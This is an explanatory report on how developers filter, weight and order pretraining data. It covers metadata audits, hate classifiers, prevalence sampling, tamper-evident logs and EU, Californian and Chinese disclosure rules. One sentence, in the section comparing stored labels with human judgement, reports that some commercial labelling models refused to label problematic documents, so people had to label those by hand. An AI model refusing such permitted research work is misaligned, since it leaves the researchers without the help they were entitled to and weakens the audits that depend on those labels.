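# Filtering and weighting pretraining data: metadata audits, hateful content and recency

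## What happens to text before a model is trained on it

A large language model is a program that developers first train on a very large body of writing, the pretraining corpus. Its only task at this stage is to predict the next piece of each document from the pieces before it. Most of the writing comes from the public web, and the rest is largely computer code, scientific papers, books and reference works. Developers use very little of it unchanged. They strip web pages down to their text, discard most of them, repeat some of the remainder and choose an order for the result. These choices affect the finished model's knowledge and writing style. Developers find it particularly hard to decide what to do with hateful content (text that attacks, dehumanises or urges hostility to people because of a group they belong to) and how much influence recent text should have.

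An invented page can illustrate what happens to text before training. It is a local newspaper's 2019 report on a trial over a racist leaflet, and it quotes two sentences from the leaflet.

### From crawl to clean text

A crawl first collects the page. Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that copies public web pages for anyone to use, publishes dated releases called snapshots. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages collected between 7 and 20 August. Of these, 0.7 billion came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The other two thirds were return visits, so a developer who combines many snapshots may collect the same court report a dozen times.

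Most of a raw web page is code, menus, adverts and cookie notices. In the August snapshot, the compressed raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes and the plain-text versions 5.84, about 7% as much. Extraction software is meant to keep the article and remove the rest. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a program called Trafilatura because it removes more of the menu text. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the AI company Reflection wrote its own extractor for its Beam model because open-source ones often corrupt or lose mathematics and code.

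The next step is language identification. A small classifier gives each document a confidence score for a language such as English, and developers choose a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.5 in *CuraWeb* (2026), a web dataset, and 0.65 in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices. In the web pool that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines, the English filter alone left 28.2% of the text.

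The Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models together with their training data, gives document counts for the whole process in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. It cut these to 38.8 billion using blocklists of spam and adult sites, limits on length, symbols and repetition within a document, and an English filter.

Then the institute removed duplicates in three passes. The first removed exact copies, using software that computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This left 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies, such as one news story under two different page headers, and left 9.8 billion. The institute kept the near-copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster, so the surviving copy of the court report might carry a date five years after the trial. The last pass deleted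 long passages that recur across documents, which took out 14% of the remaining text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, found one such passage, a drop-down menu of month names, 156,000 times in Common Crawl. At the end the institute had 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of what it started with.

### Scores for quality and harm

The documents that remain after filtering get quality scores. For Olmo 3, a classifier learned to distinguish chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations from a sample of ordinary web pages. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to a helpful answer, so a competent court report may get only a middling score. The institute also sorted documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands.

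Developers don't agree on what a quality score should reward. Reflection tested two widely used public classifiers on a small set of good and bad pages chosen by its staff. The two classifiers ranked a good page above a bad one 65% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reflection's own classifier did so 91% of the time. The test probably favoured that classifier, since Reflection created both, and it deliberately included hard cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Still, the public classifiers' low scores suggest that "high quality" in one corpus needn't mean the same in another. Reflection also found that a standard set of rule-based filters would have discarded 80–88% of the technical web text it ended up using.

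Some of this filtering may be unnecessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that DCLM-Baseline, a popular filtered web dataset, keeps 2.1% of its original pool, but the paper's experiments suggest that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to poor text.

Pipelines filter harmful text at different stages. A blocklist removes whole sites near the start, before any software examines the wording of their pages. The JoyAI pipeline scores safety late in the process, alongside factual accuracy, coherence and several other qualities. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This rule removes the same share from every language, however much toxic text its pages contain. It could also remove a court report in which a journalist quotes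 a toxic leaflet, because the leaflet's words appear on the page.

The software can record what it did at each of these steps. The resulting curation metadata (source, dates, language, scores, duplicates, each filter's decision) is often the only way to find out later why a document is in the corpus or missing from it.

### Mixing, shuffling and training

The court report now joins text from other sources. Despite their different names, these sources overlap, because several well-known datasets are different selections from Common Crawl. The MobileLLM-R2 team removed 11.6% of its pool by deleting duplicates across sources as well as within them.

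Developers then decide how much of each source to use. A source's sampling weight is how often training draws on it relative to its share of the corpus. In Beam's case the weights follow from Reflection's token counts (a token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which models process text):

| Source in the Beam corpus | Share of distinct tokens | Share of training tokens | Average passes | Sampling weight |
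|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 40.2% | 35.0% | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Multilingual web | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Code | 26.6% | 35.5% | 2.32 | 1.33 |
| Science and mathematics | 19.6% | 23.9% | 2.11 | 1.22 |

English web text was used one and a half times on average in training, but its weight is still below 1 because code and science were repeated more. For Olmo 3, the institute chose the proportions of its training data by experiment. It trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, fitted formulas that predict test results from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. Within a web topic, it repeated the better pages up to seven times.

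The last step before training is to shuffle the data. Reflection fixed the exact order of its data in advance, in sequences of 16,384 tokens, and recorded which document each stretch came from. It cut long documents into pieces and scattered them, because otherwise one document can dominate several neighbouring batches. A separate job checked the proportions, the token counts and the shuffle before training began.

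A batch is the group of sequences that a model processes before each update to its parameters (the numbers that make up the model). Li and colleagues trained Index-1.9B, a model with 1.9 billion parameters, on 2.8 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million tokens, so they updated its parameters about 700,000 times.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 3.0 when *p* is 0.05. The loss on a batch is the average over its tokens.

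The optimiser uses the loss to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Li and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimiser. It smooths its adjustments over many batches and shrinks the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay).

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For Index-1.9B, it rose to 0.0005 over the first 100 steps, stayed there for most of the run, and fell to a hundredth of that value over the last 400 billion tokens. Schedules like this one are part of the reason a batch's place in the run can affect how strongly the finished model retains it.

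### Filtering, weighting and ordering

A developer can control whether a model trains on a text by filtering, how often by weighting, and when by ordering. Filtering out a text amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In the Olmo 3 scheme, a curve assigns a number of copies to each level of quality, and in one illustration the bottom 40% of pages get no copies while the top 5% get seven. Removing duplicates also changes weights. The menu of month names had a weight of 156,000 that nobody had chosen, and the institute removed copies thoroughly so that any later repetition would be deliberate.

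Of the three levers, developers most often leave ordering to chance, by shuffling the data. The usual exception is mid-training, a late stage of pretraining with a changed mixture. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with far more mathematics, code and question-answering than the 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining before it. Li and colleagues likewise raised the share of books, encyclopedias and papers while the learning rate fell. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PCMIND-2.1-KAIYUAN-2B Technical Report*, used all three levers for one small model. They selected data by quality and split training into five phases, with the best documents appearing in several of them. In the last three phases, they also sorted the documents within each scored dataset from worst to best.

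Researchers use "recent data" in two senses. Text has training-order recency if the model was trained on it late in training, regardless of when it was written. Text has calendar recency if it was written recently or contains recent facts. For example, a 2019 court report in the final batch has only training-order recency, while a page from August 2026 in the first batch has only calendar recency.

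### Measuring a filter's mistakes

A filter for hateful text can miss hateful documents and flag harmless ones. Suppose it checks ten documents, four hateful and six harmless, and flags three of the hateful ones and two of the harmless ones, including a court report.

- Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly hateful: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of truly hateful documents that the filter flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
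- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.

None of these measures is much use alone. A filter that flagged all ten documents would have perfect recall, but a precision of 40% and a false-positive rate of 100%.

Real corpora contain a much smaller proportion of hateful text, so the worked examples from here on use a larger invented corpus of 10 million web documents and 10 billion tokens. That averages 1,000 tokens per document, close to the roughly 930 in the Olmo 3 pool. Under the definition adopted, 0.5% of the documents, or 50,000, are hateful. With batches of 4 million tokens, one pass through the corpus takes 2,500 steps, and a well-shuffled batch holds around 4,000 documents, about 20 of them hateful.

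The 0.5% is made up, but its scale is realistic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label a million pages from each of three web datasets. It classed 0.2% of pages in Common Crawl as promoting hate or violence, and 0.3% in each of C4 and FineWeb, two filtered datasets made from Common Crawl. Pages that discuss hate or violence without promoting it, as the court report does, were several times more common, at 1.2% of Common Crawl and 3.5% of FineWeb. Older estimates are much higher. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on a sample of Common Crawl, one of which only matched text against a list of words and phrases. The detectors flagged between 4.0% and 6.4% of websites. Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as hateful and how it searched for it, rather than from a change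 in the web.

Filtering is harder when the target is rare, as a much simpler detector in the Beam pipeline shows. Reflection used a model to transcribe scanned pages, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself. A detector for such pages had a recall of 92.0%, a precision of 89.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.06%. These figures imply that about one page in 180 was faulty, which is roughly the rate of hateful documents in the invented corpus. Runaway repetition is much easier to recognise than hatred, and the detector wrongly flagged only 6 in every 10,000 clean pages, but about one flag in ten was still a mistake.

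## Auditing curation metadata before training

Nobody can read ten million documents, so a developer has to look for most filtering mistakes in the curation metadata. In an audit, the developer runs automatic checks on this metadata and has people read small samples of the text. It is better to do this before training, when a fault can be corrected by rerunning one filter, because correcting it afterwards may require a new training run.

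### What to record

The developer needs a record for each document, a record for each run of a filter, and the outcome of that run for the document. For the court report on the racist leaflet, they might look like this (the values are invented):

| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Identifier | doc-0048213 |
| Document | Source | Common Crawl, August 2026 snapshot, with page address |
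| Document | Dates | Crawled 12 August 2026; published 14 March 2019 |
| Document | Licence | Unknown |
| Document | Language | English, score 0.98 |
| Document | Copies found | 12, of which 1 kept |
| Document | Length | 940 tokens |
| Document | Other scores | Quality 0.46 (quality classifier, version 3); topic: crime and law |
| Filter run | Classifier | Hate classifier, version 2.1; reads the first 512 tokens |
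| Filter run | Threshold | Remove at 0.80 or above |
| Filter run | Documents | 10,000,000 in; 70,000 removed; 9,930,000 kept |
| Filter run | Date and person responsible | 3 September 2026; name |
| Outcome | Score | 0.83 |
| Outcome | Decision | Removed |
| Outcome | Reason | Score above threshold; highest-scoring passage is the leaflet quotation |

An auditor can tell from this that the quotation caused the removal and that the score was only just over the threshold, neither of which would be clear from the word "removed" alone.

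The amount of text the classifier reads is easy to leave out. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm with two models and used the higher score. One model read at most 512 tokens, just over half of the court report, so it would miss the leaflet quotation if that came near the end.

Each score also needs a note of what produced it and how it is used. In the synthetic speech dataset audited in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an alert from speech-recognition software marks a recording as possibly inconsistent but leaves it in the training data, while a marker for a deliberately planted error removes it. Merging the two into one "quality" column would make it impossible to tell which recordings to train on.

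Publication dates are often missing. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) extracted them from web pages because, they say, existing pipelines don't keep them. Recorded dates can also be wrong, a problem that comes up again with calendar recency. Some other fields, such as source, also matter for legal disclosure.

### Missing values, impossible values and totals

The quickest checks don't require reading any documents. The auditor counts the blank entries for each field in each source, then looks for entries that can't be right, such as a publication date later than the crawl date, or a document marked as kept despite a score above the filter's threshold.

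Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web dataset covering more than a thousand languages. They gave a language model read-only tools for querying the metadata of 26.5 million documents and let it read up to 300 documents per run. The model had to find systematic faults and write a rule for each one that ordinary software could rerun.

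One fault was a language score above 1, which is impossible for a probability. It affected 40.4% of the documents in the Slovak corpus, where the highest score was 1.00001. The excess arose because the language-identification software adds 0.00001 to each probability before taking its logarithm, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and the pipeline stored the result unchanged. The same fault appeared in 11 of the 12 language portions that the team checked. It did not damage the text, but discarding every document with an impossible score would have removed two fifths of the Slovak corpus.

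The team also found 13 identifiers that each belonged to two documents with different text. That is a tiny number out of 26.5 million, but labels stored under those identifiers could be attached to the wrong page.

Blank fields are more dangerous when software treats them as zeros. The original release of the Slovak data lacks several columns that a later redistribution added. When Šuppa and colleagues ran their seven content checks on the original, the software reported five of them as "unmeasurable". If it had read the missing columns as zeros, all five would have passed. A hate classifier that crashes partway through a run can cause a similar error if the pipeline fills the gaps with a score of 0, because every unscored document then looks harmless.

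The totals should also add up, with every document that enters a filter counted as either kept or removed. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports these counts in full for a collection of TikTok comments. The researchers started with 467,660 comments, removed 189,758 in eleven steps and had 277,902 left. The largest step removed 86,883 comments that consisted only of emoji. The figures for the eleven steps add up to the total removed. If the numbers don't add up, the software has lost documents that no filter removed, or has counted some twice.

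Auditors need to be equally careful about the denominator of each percentage. The hateful share of a raw crawl can differ substantially from the share after deduplication, because some hateful pages exist in thousands of copies and others in only one. The speech-data audit never uses a count from one population as the denominator for another. It stores each finding with the population, the unit of counting, the check, the risk and the claim it supports.

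### Counting by source, date and topic

Some faults appear only when an auditor counts documents by two fields at once. The largest fault in the Slovak corpus was a content farm, a network of 1,408,437 machine-generated pages that made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The pages had passed every filter. Their average language score was 0.98, they had no near-duplicates, and 86.6% would also have passed much stricter thresholds.

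Counting pages by website and snapshot made the farm obvious. All the pages were on two free hosting domains. They were almost absent before 2022 but reached 38.7% of one snapshot in 2023. A native speaker who read 19 of the pages, without knowing where they came from, judged 74% of them faulty.

Šuppa and colleagues also showed the same model 300 documents chosen by simple rules, without giving it any tools. The best rule, which picked the documents with the lowest language scores, led to four confirmed faults. The runs with tools led to two or three each and cost more than twice as much, but they had the advantage of measuring how common each fault was across the whole corpus.

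To audit a filter for hateful content, it helps to tabulate its decisions by source, topic, language and date. If most removals come from a single forum, a blocklist might be more accurate. If they come from news and history pages, the filter is probably removing text that discusses hatred as well as text that expresses it. Removal rates by social group need a separate check because a table of topics won't show them.

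Tables like these are only as informative as the labels in them, and most web datasets have a single quality score. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to label documents in 57 languages for 18 properties, including completeness, educational value, depth of reasoning, commercial bias, safety and the presence of personal information. They released just over three billion sets of labels for existing datasets, in English and 14 other European languages. The largest model can label a million documents in about 10 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip, so it could label the invented corpus in a little over 100 hours.

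The labels show that documents with the same quality score can differ widely. The web dataset Nemotron-CC sorts its documents into five quality tiers. When the team labelled 10,000 documents from each tier, the higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still contained pure marketing, pages with little information and incomplete texts. A developer who filtered by tier alone couldn't remove these without also losing the good documents in that tier.

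The team also compared German text from several sources. It rated 21.4% of documents from a collection of PDFs as excellent quality, against 2.4% of the German pages in FineWeb2. The PDFs were also about twelve times as likely to contain analytical reasoning. Developers can use these differences between sources to decide where to look for such text, which they couldn't do with an overall average.

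The labels are much less useful for hateful content. The safety property has five levels, and hate speech falls under "harmful", together with self-harm content and dangerous instructions. An auditor can use that label to find documents to read, but not to estimate how many documents are hateful.

### Comparing stored labels with human judgement

To check whether stored labels are right, auditors hide them and ask people to relabel a sample of the documents, because readers tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Mixing in randomly chosen documents as a baseline also helps. Šuppa and colleagues did both, and the results did not support one of their model's findings. The model had identified a second content farm, but a native speaker found fault with only 7% of its pages, compared with 8% of the random ones.

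Simple percentages of agreement mean little when the target is rare. Suppose two people read 2,000 documents and each labels 10 as hateful, but they agree on only 5 of those. They still give the same answer for 1,990 of the 2,000 documents, or 99.5%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two readers who each label a random 0.5% of documents as hateful would agree on 99.0% of all documents. Kappa is therefore (0.995 − 0.990) / (1 − 0.990), or about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

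Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a hate-speech dataset labelled by a panel of six model judges. Three people each labelled the same 400 texts from it. The average kappa between pairs of people was only 0.411, while the kappa between their majority label and the model label was 0.727. The model labels matched the human labels on 98% of the 281 texts where all three people agreed. On the other 119, the figures imply that the model labels matched the majority only about 60% of the time. An auditor who compares stored labels with one person's opinion will therefore find many disagreements that aren't evidence of classifier error. An audit needs at least three readers per document, and the documents they disagree on should be reviewed separately.

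The largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 on a test of 3,000 documents. This score is an average of several measures of agreement across 17 properties, not the share of labels that were correct. Most of the measures are a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The model's labels were compared with those of a larger model, Gemini-3-Pro, rather than with human labels. The result therefore shows that a small model can imitate a large one fairly closely at a much lower cost, but not how often either model is right.

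Another reason to doubt the metadata on harmful text is that some of the commercial models that produced the training labels refused to label problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand. Training examples may therefore be scarcest for the documents that a hate audit is meant to find.

### How many documents to read

At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 documents from the invented corpus should contain about 10 hateful ones, but chance alone could easily make it 5 or 15. Even after reading that many documents, auditors would have only a rough estimate, so they should report a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in, say, 95% of such samples.

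*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the textbook formula for samples of moderate size. For an observed share *p̂* in a sample of *n* documents, it runs between these two values:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 10 hateful documents in 2,000, the interval runs from 0.27% to 0.92%, or about 27,000 to 92,000 documents in the whole corpus. The auditors would have to read around 19,000 documents to narrow the interval to about 0.1 percentage points either way.

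Auditors who find no hateful documents in a sample can still calculate an upper limit on their prevalence. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true prevalence and *n* is the sample size. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. For a clean sample of 2,000, the limit is 0.15%, so the corpus could still contain 15,000 hateful documents. For a clean sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or 100,000 documents. Even at the true prevalence of 0.5%, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no hateful documents, so finding none is weak evidence that the corpus is clean.

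These calculations assume that the readers make no mistakes. If they wrongly label 0.5% of harmless documents as hateful, they will add about 10 false cases to the 10 real ones and double the estimate. A second reader should check every document that the first labels hateful.

#### Using the classifier's score to choose what to read

Auditors can learn more from the same amount of reading if they sample high-scoring and low-scoring documents separately. The simplest split is at the filter's threshold, between the documents it removed and those it kept.

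Suppose the filter removed 70,000 documents, of which 42,000 (60%) are hateful, and kept 9.93 million, of which 8,000 are hateful. If the auditors read 200 removed documents and 1,800 kept ones, they can expect about 120 hateful documents among the removed ones and one or two among the kept ones.

The sample contains 120 hateful documents among the 200 removed ones and one among the 1,800 kept ones. These counts need different weights because each removed document in the sample represents 350 in the corpus (70,000 / 200), while each kept one represents about 5,500. The weighted estimate is therefore about 47,500 hateful documents (42,000 + 5,500). Adding the raw counts would give 121 out of 2,000, which overstates the prevalence at 6%.

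The typical error of such an estimate is about 7,100 documents. A simple random sample of 2,000 has a typical error of about 15,800, and it would need about 10,000 documents to match the divided sample. The auditors also get 120 removed documents that are truly hateful and 80 that are not, which is enough to estimate the filter's precision to within about 7 percentage points.

Almost all of the remaining error comes from the documents the filter kept. Even if the auditors find no hateful text in the 1,800 they read from this group, the upper limit is still about 16,500 hateful documents. One remedy is to divide the kept documents further by score and read more of those just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common.

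Researchers use the same approach elsewhere. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples high-risk posts more often and then weights each one by 1 divided by its chance of selection. The system uses the risk score only to choose which posts to review, never as a label, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier saves less reading. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) groups texts by a classifier's prediction to estimate numbers of hate crimes. The researchers wanted figures for particular kinds, such as antisemitic crimes, so it made sense to read more of the texts that the classifier flagged. A good estimate of the total requires reading more of the other texts.

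#### A real count

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist text in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. They tried four language models and three definitions of extremism, and used another model, GPT-4o mini, to check every flag. Extremist text differs from hateful content, but it is similarly rare and poses the same counting problem.

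The results depended far more on the model and definition than on sampling error. Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents, or 0.68% of the sample, under a definition based on hostility between groups. Gemma 4 flagged 195, or 0.10%, under the British government's definition. The margin of error from sampling for the lower figure is about 27 documents either way. The counts still differed after GPT-4o mini checked the flags, at 286 and 150. A confidence interval doesn't account for this disagreement, so auditors should publish the definition and the model alongside it.

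Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech without extremist ideas, and four were news articles. Mattheis could not judge another four because the local context was too unfamiliar. The team presents its estimates as a lower bound because it had no good way to count the extremist documents that the models missed. The estimates are a lower bound only if the confirmed flags are correct, and Mattheis's reading suggests that many of them are not.

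The arithmetic above is why the misses were so hard to count. Even if Mattheis had read 3,000 of the unflagged documents and found nothing extremist, the full sample could still have contained about 200 missed documents, nearly as many as Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had found between them.

### Counting phrases: data safety report cards

Searching a whole corpus for particular phrases takes much less computation. Maini and colleagues propose that every new pretraining dataset come with a data safety report card. One half of the card shows how many documents in a sample received each safety score, from 0 to 5. The other half shows how often certain phrases occur per million tokens, in 14 categories such as violent crime, privacy and hate. The phrase counts come from Infini-gram, a search index that can count any phrase in a very large corpus.

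A report card allows quick comparisons between datasets, and anyone with access to the text can repeat the search. But the phrase list for hate includes "hate speech", "hate group", "ethnic cleansing" and "racial superiority", which are mostly terms people use to describe or condemn hatred. The court report might well contain two of these phrases, while the leaflet could call for the expulsion of an entire people without using any. Maini and colleagues accept that the counts shouldn't fall to zero, since text that explains a sensitive topic has to name it.

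The hate counts are therefore a poor measure of how much hateful text a corpus contains. They may be more useful for detecting over-filtering. If the phrase "hate speech" becomes much rarer after hate filtering, the filter has probably removed a good deal of journalism and research, and the auditors should read a sample of the removed pages that contain the phrase.

### Reproducing a decision and keeping the log honest

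The auditor should be able to use the log to reproduce any decision. For the court report, that means retrieving the exact text, running version 2.1 of the hate classifier on its first 512 tokens and getting a score of 0.83 again. If the score is 0.61, the log is wrong or incomplete. Perhaps somebody updated the classifier without changing its version number, or the pipeline scored the page before removing its menus.

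Ties in a ranking can prevent an audit from being reproduced exactly. Šuppa and colleagues reran 147 logged queries from their audit and got the same rows for 144 of them. The other three returned a fixed number of results from a ranked list, and several items tied for the last place in those results, so the database could return any of them. A filter that keeps "the top 10%" of documents has the same problem when documents tie at the cutoff. The log should specify how the software breaks ties and include the seed of any random choice.

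A log is also poor evidence if somebody can edit it undetected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a permanent log that covers a model from data collection to use. For pretraining data, it would list each source and its licence, the filtering and deduplication rules, and the resulting dataset versions. It would also record who approved the data, and who allowed an exception for a particular source and why. Developers often leave such decisions in emails.

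To make changes detectable, the software gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the hate filter's threshold in the log from 0.80 to 0.90, the entry no longer matches its hash. If the person recalculates that hash, the next entry no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the proposal also suggests adding digital signatures and storing copies of the hashes with an outside timestamping service.

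The team built a small working version for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and deployment, but hasn't shown it on a pretraining corpus. Logging ten million decisions per filter would make the log very long, so a developer could instead add one entry per filter run, with a hash of the file that contains the individual decisions.

None of this guarantees that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. The log would preserve a wrong licence or a mistaken reason. Ojewale and colleagues point out that the log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

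### Shared mistakes and effects of training

Errors that all the labelling models share are the hardest to find. Several models may have learned from similar text, or from each other's labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect propella-1, because its training and test labels both came from leading commercial models, and close agreement might hide mistakes those models share. For example, if the models all treat a quoted slur as an attack, they will all mislabel a court report that quotes one.

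The Slovak audit contains a clear example from a simpler task. The dataset had labels from three additional language-identification programs, and all three mistook informal Slovak without accents for Czech. The model found this error by reading pages during a pilot run, and it estimated that about half of the pages all three had labeled Czech were not faulty. A set of difficult test sentences, each with one correct language, had not revealed the problem. On those sentences, all three programs chose Czech 257 times and were right 256 times.

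Adding more models won't solve the problem if they share a blind spot. Human readers from outside the labelling process can help, especially if they know the language and the context. They have blind spots too, as the four unclear documents in the Dolma study show, but they are less likely to miss the same things as the models.

Other effects appear only once a model has trained on the data, because the metadata describe each text separately while a model learns from all of them together, in a particular order. Idahl and colleagues have not yet tested whether filtering with their 18 properties produces better models. Maini and colleagues did train models on differently filtered data. Contrary to what their safety scores would suggest, the model trained only on the safest-rated text was more likely to comply with harmful requests than the one trained on unfiltered text.

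## What the law requires developers to record about training data

Developers keep most curation metadata by choice, but some governments now require part of it. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish a summary of their training data by the time they release a model. Two Chinese national standards apply earlier, starting when developers choose their sources, but developers show these records to assessors and officials rather than the public.

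### Who must act, and when

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| When | On release at the latest | Before release and before each substantial modification | Before and after collecting data, and before training |
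| In force since | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| What they produce | A public summary on an official template | Public documentation in any format | Internal records, and metadata for the texts |
| Who can check it | The EU's AI Office | Nobody named in the section | The provider, outside assessors and the authorities |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that EU providers must fill in, including for open-source models. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may leave out information they can't recover if they justify the gaps.

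The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) created California's documentation duty, and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* gives the wording as amended a year later. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers also include individuals, public agencies and anyone who substantially modifies a system. The law exempts systems used only for security or aircraft operation, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

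CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated China's general standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers data in more detail. Both are "recommended" standards, so neither is binding by itself. But the drafters intended the general standard for use when services register with the authorities. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft as a supporting document for regulations that have governed generative AI services since 2023.

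### What the public summaries contain

An EU provider reports the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The invented corpus of 10 billion tokens falls in the middle box, along with corpora up to a thousand times larger. The provider also describes the languages and kinds of text and gives the month it last collected data.

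How much providers must disclose about a source depends on its type. They must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type, measured after filtering. If they crawled the web themselves, they must name the crawler, give the months of collection and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rightsholders, providers need only say that they used some and whether it is text, images or something else.

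The court report in the invented corpus came from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, so the provider would name Common Crawl and could leave out the newspaper's domain.

Filtering comes up in a short section on illegal content, where the provider describes in general terms the measures it took, such as blocklists, keywords or classifiers. It may keep the details secret. The section covers only content that is illegal under EU law, and the Commission's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Hateful content isn't among them, and some of it is lawful. The Commission also excludes "data selection practices", such as those that make a model more capable. A provider could reasonably conclude that it needn't mention a filter for lawful hateful text in this section. It might have to mention one elsewhere, because a provider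 that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part.

California's law lists twelve items that developers must disclose, but provides no template. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, and state whether they bought or licensed them and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. They must also give the number of data points (a range is enough), the collection period and the date they first used each dataset. On filtering, they must say whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why. The law requires a "high-level summary" and sets no minimum beyond that.

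Both sets of dates refer to when the data was collected, so the court report would count as August 2026 data in either summary, although the newspaper published it in March 2019. Neither law requires developers to record sampling weights or the order of training, and the Commission expressly leaves out the exact mix of sources.

### China's limit on harmful text

Under the Chinese standards, a provider takes a random sample from each proposed source before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples again, and if the share is above 5%, it must not train on the source's data. The second check can catch a source that has changed or one whose first sample was unusually clean.

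The standards don't set a size for these samples, and size matters a lot when a source is near the threshold. With a sample of 100 documents, a source with 8% harmful text would pass about 18% of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as a source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. Suppose 20,000 documents in the invented corpus come from one forum, and 1,600 of them, or 8%, are hateful. A provider who treats the forum as a source has to discard all 20,000. A provider who treats the Common Crawl snapshot as the source finds 0.5% hateful text overall and keeps the forum's documents. Providers have a reason to prefer the larger unit, because under the pretraining specification each source should also supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and very few websites could supply 100,000 of the 10 million documents.

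The provider must then filter all the remaining data, regardless of the sampling result, and record what it did. The pretraining specification requires the metadata to include the web address of each page, or the name of the dataset and the organisation it came from. Assessors check the records for the filtering method and its results.

#### Hatred in the risk list

The 5% threshold covers 29 kinds of risk, which the general standard puts in four groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes "promotion of ethnic hatred" as well as subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second group is discrimination, with separate entries for ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. Religion has no entry of its own and presumably falls under beliefs, so it is less clear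 where hatred of a religious group belongs than hatred of an ethnic one. The last two groups are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and violations of personal rights, such as invasion of privacy.

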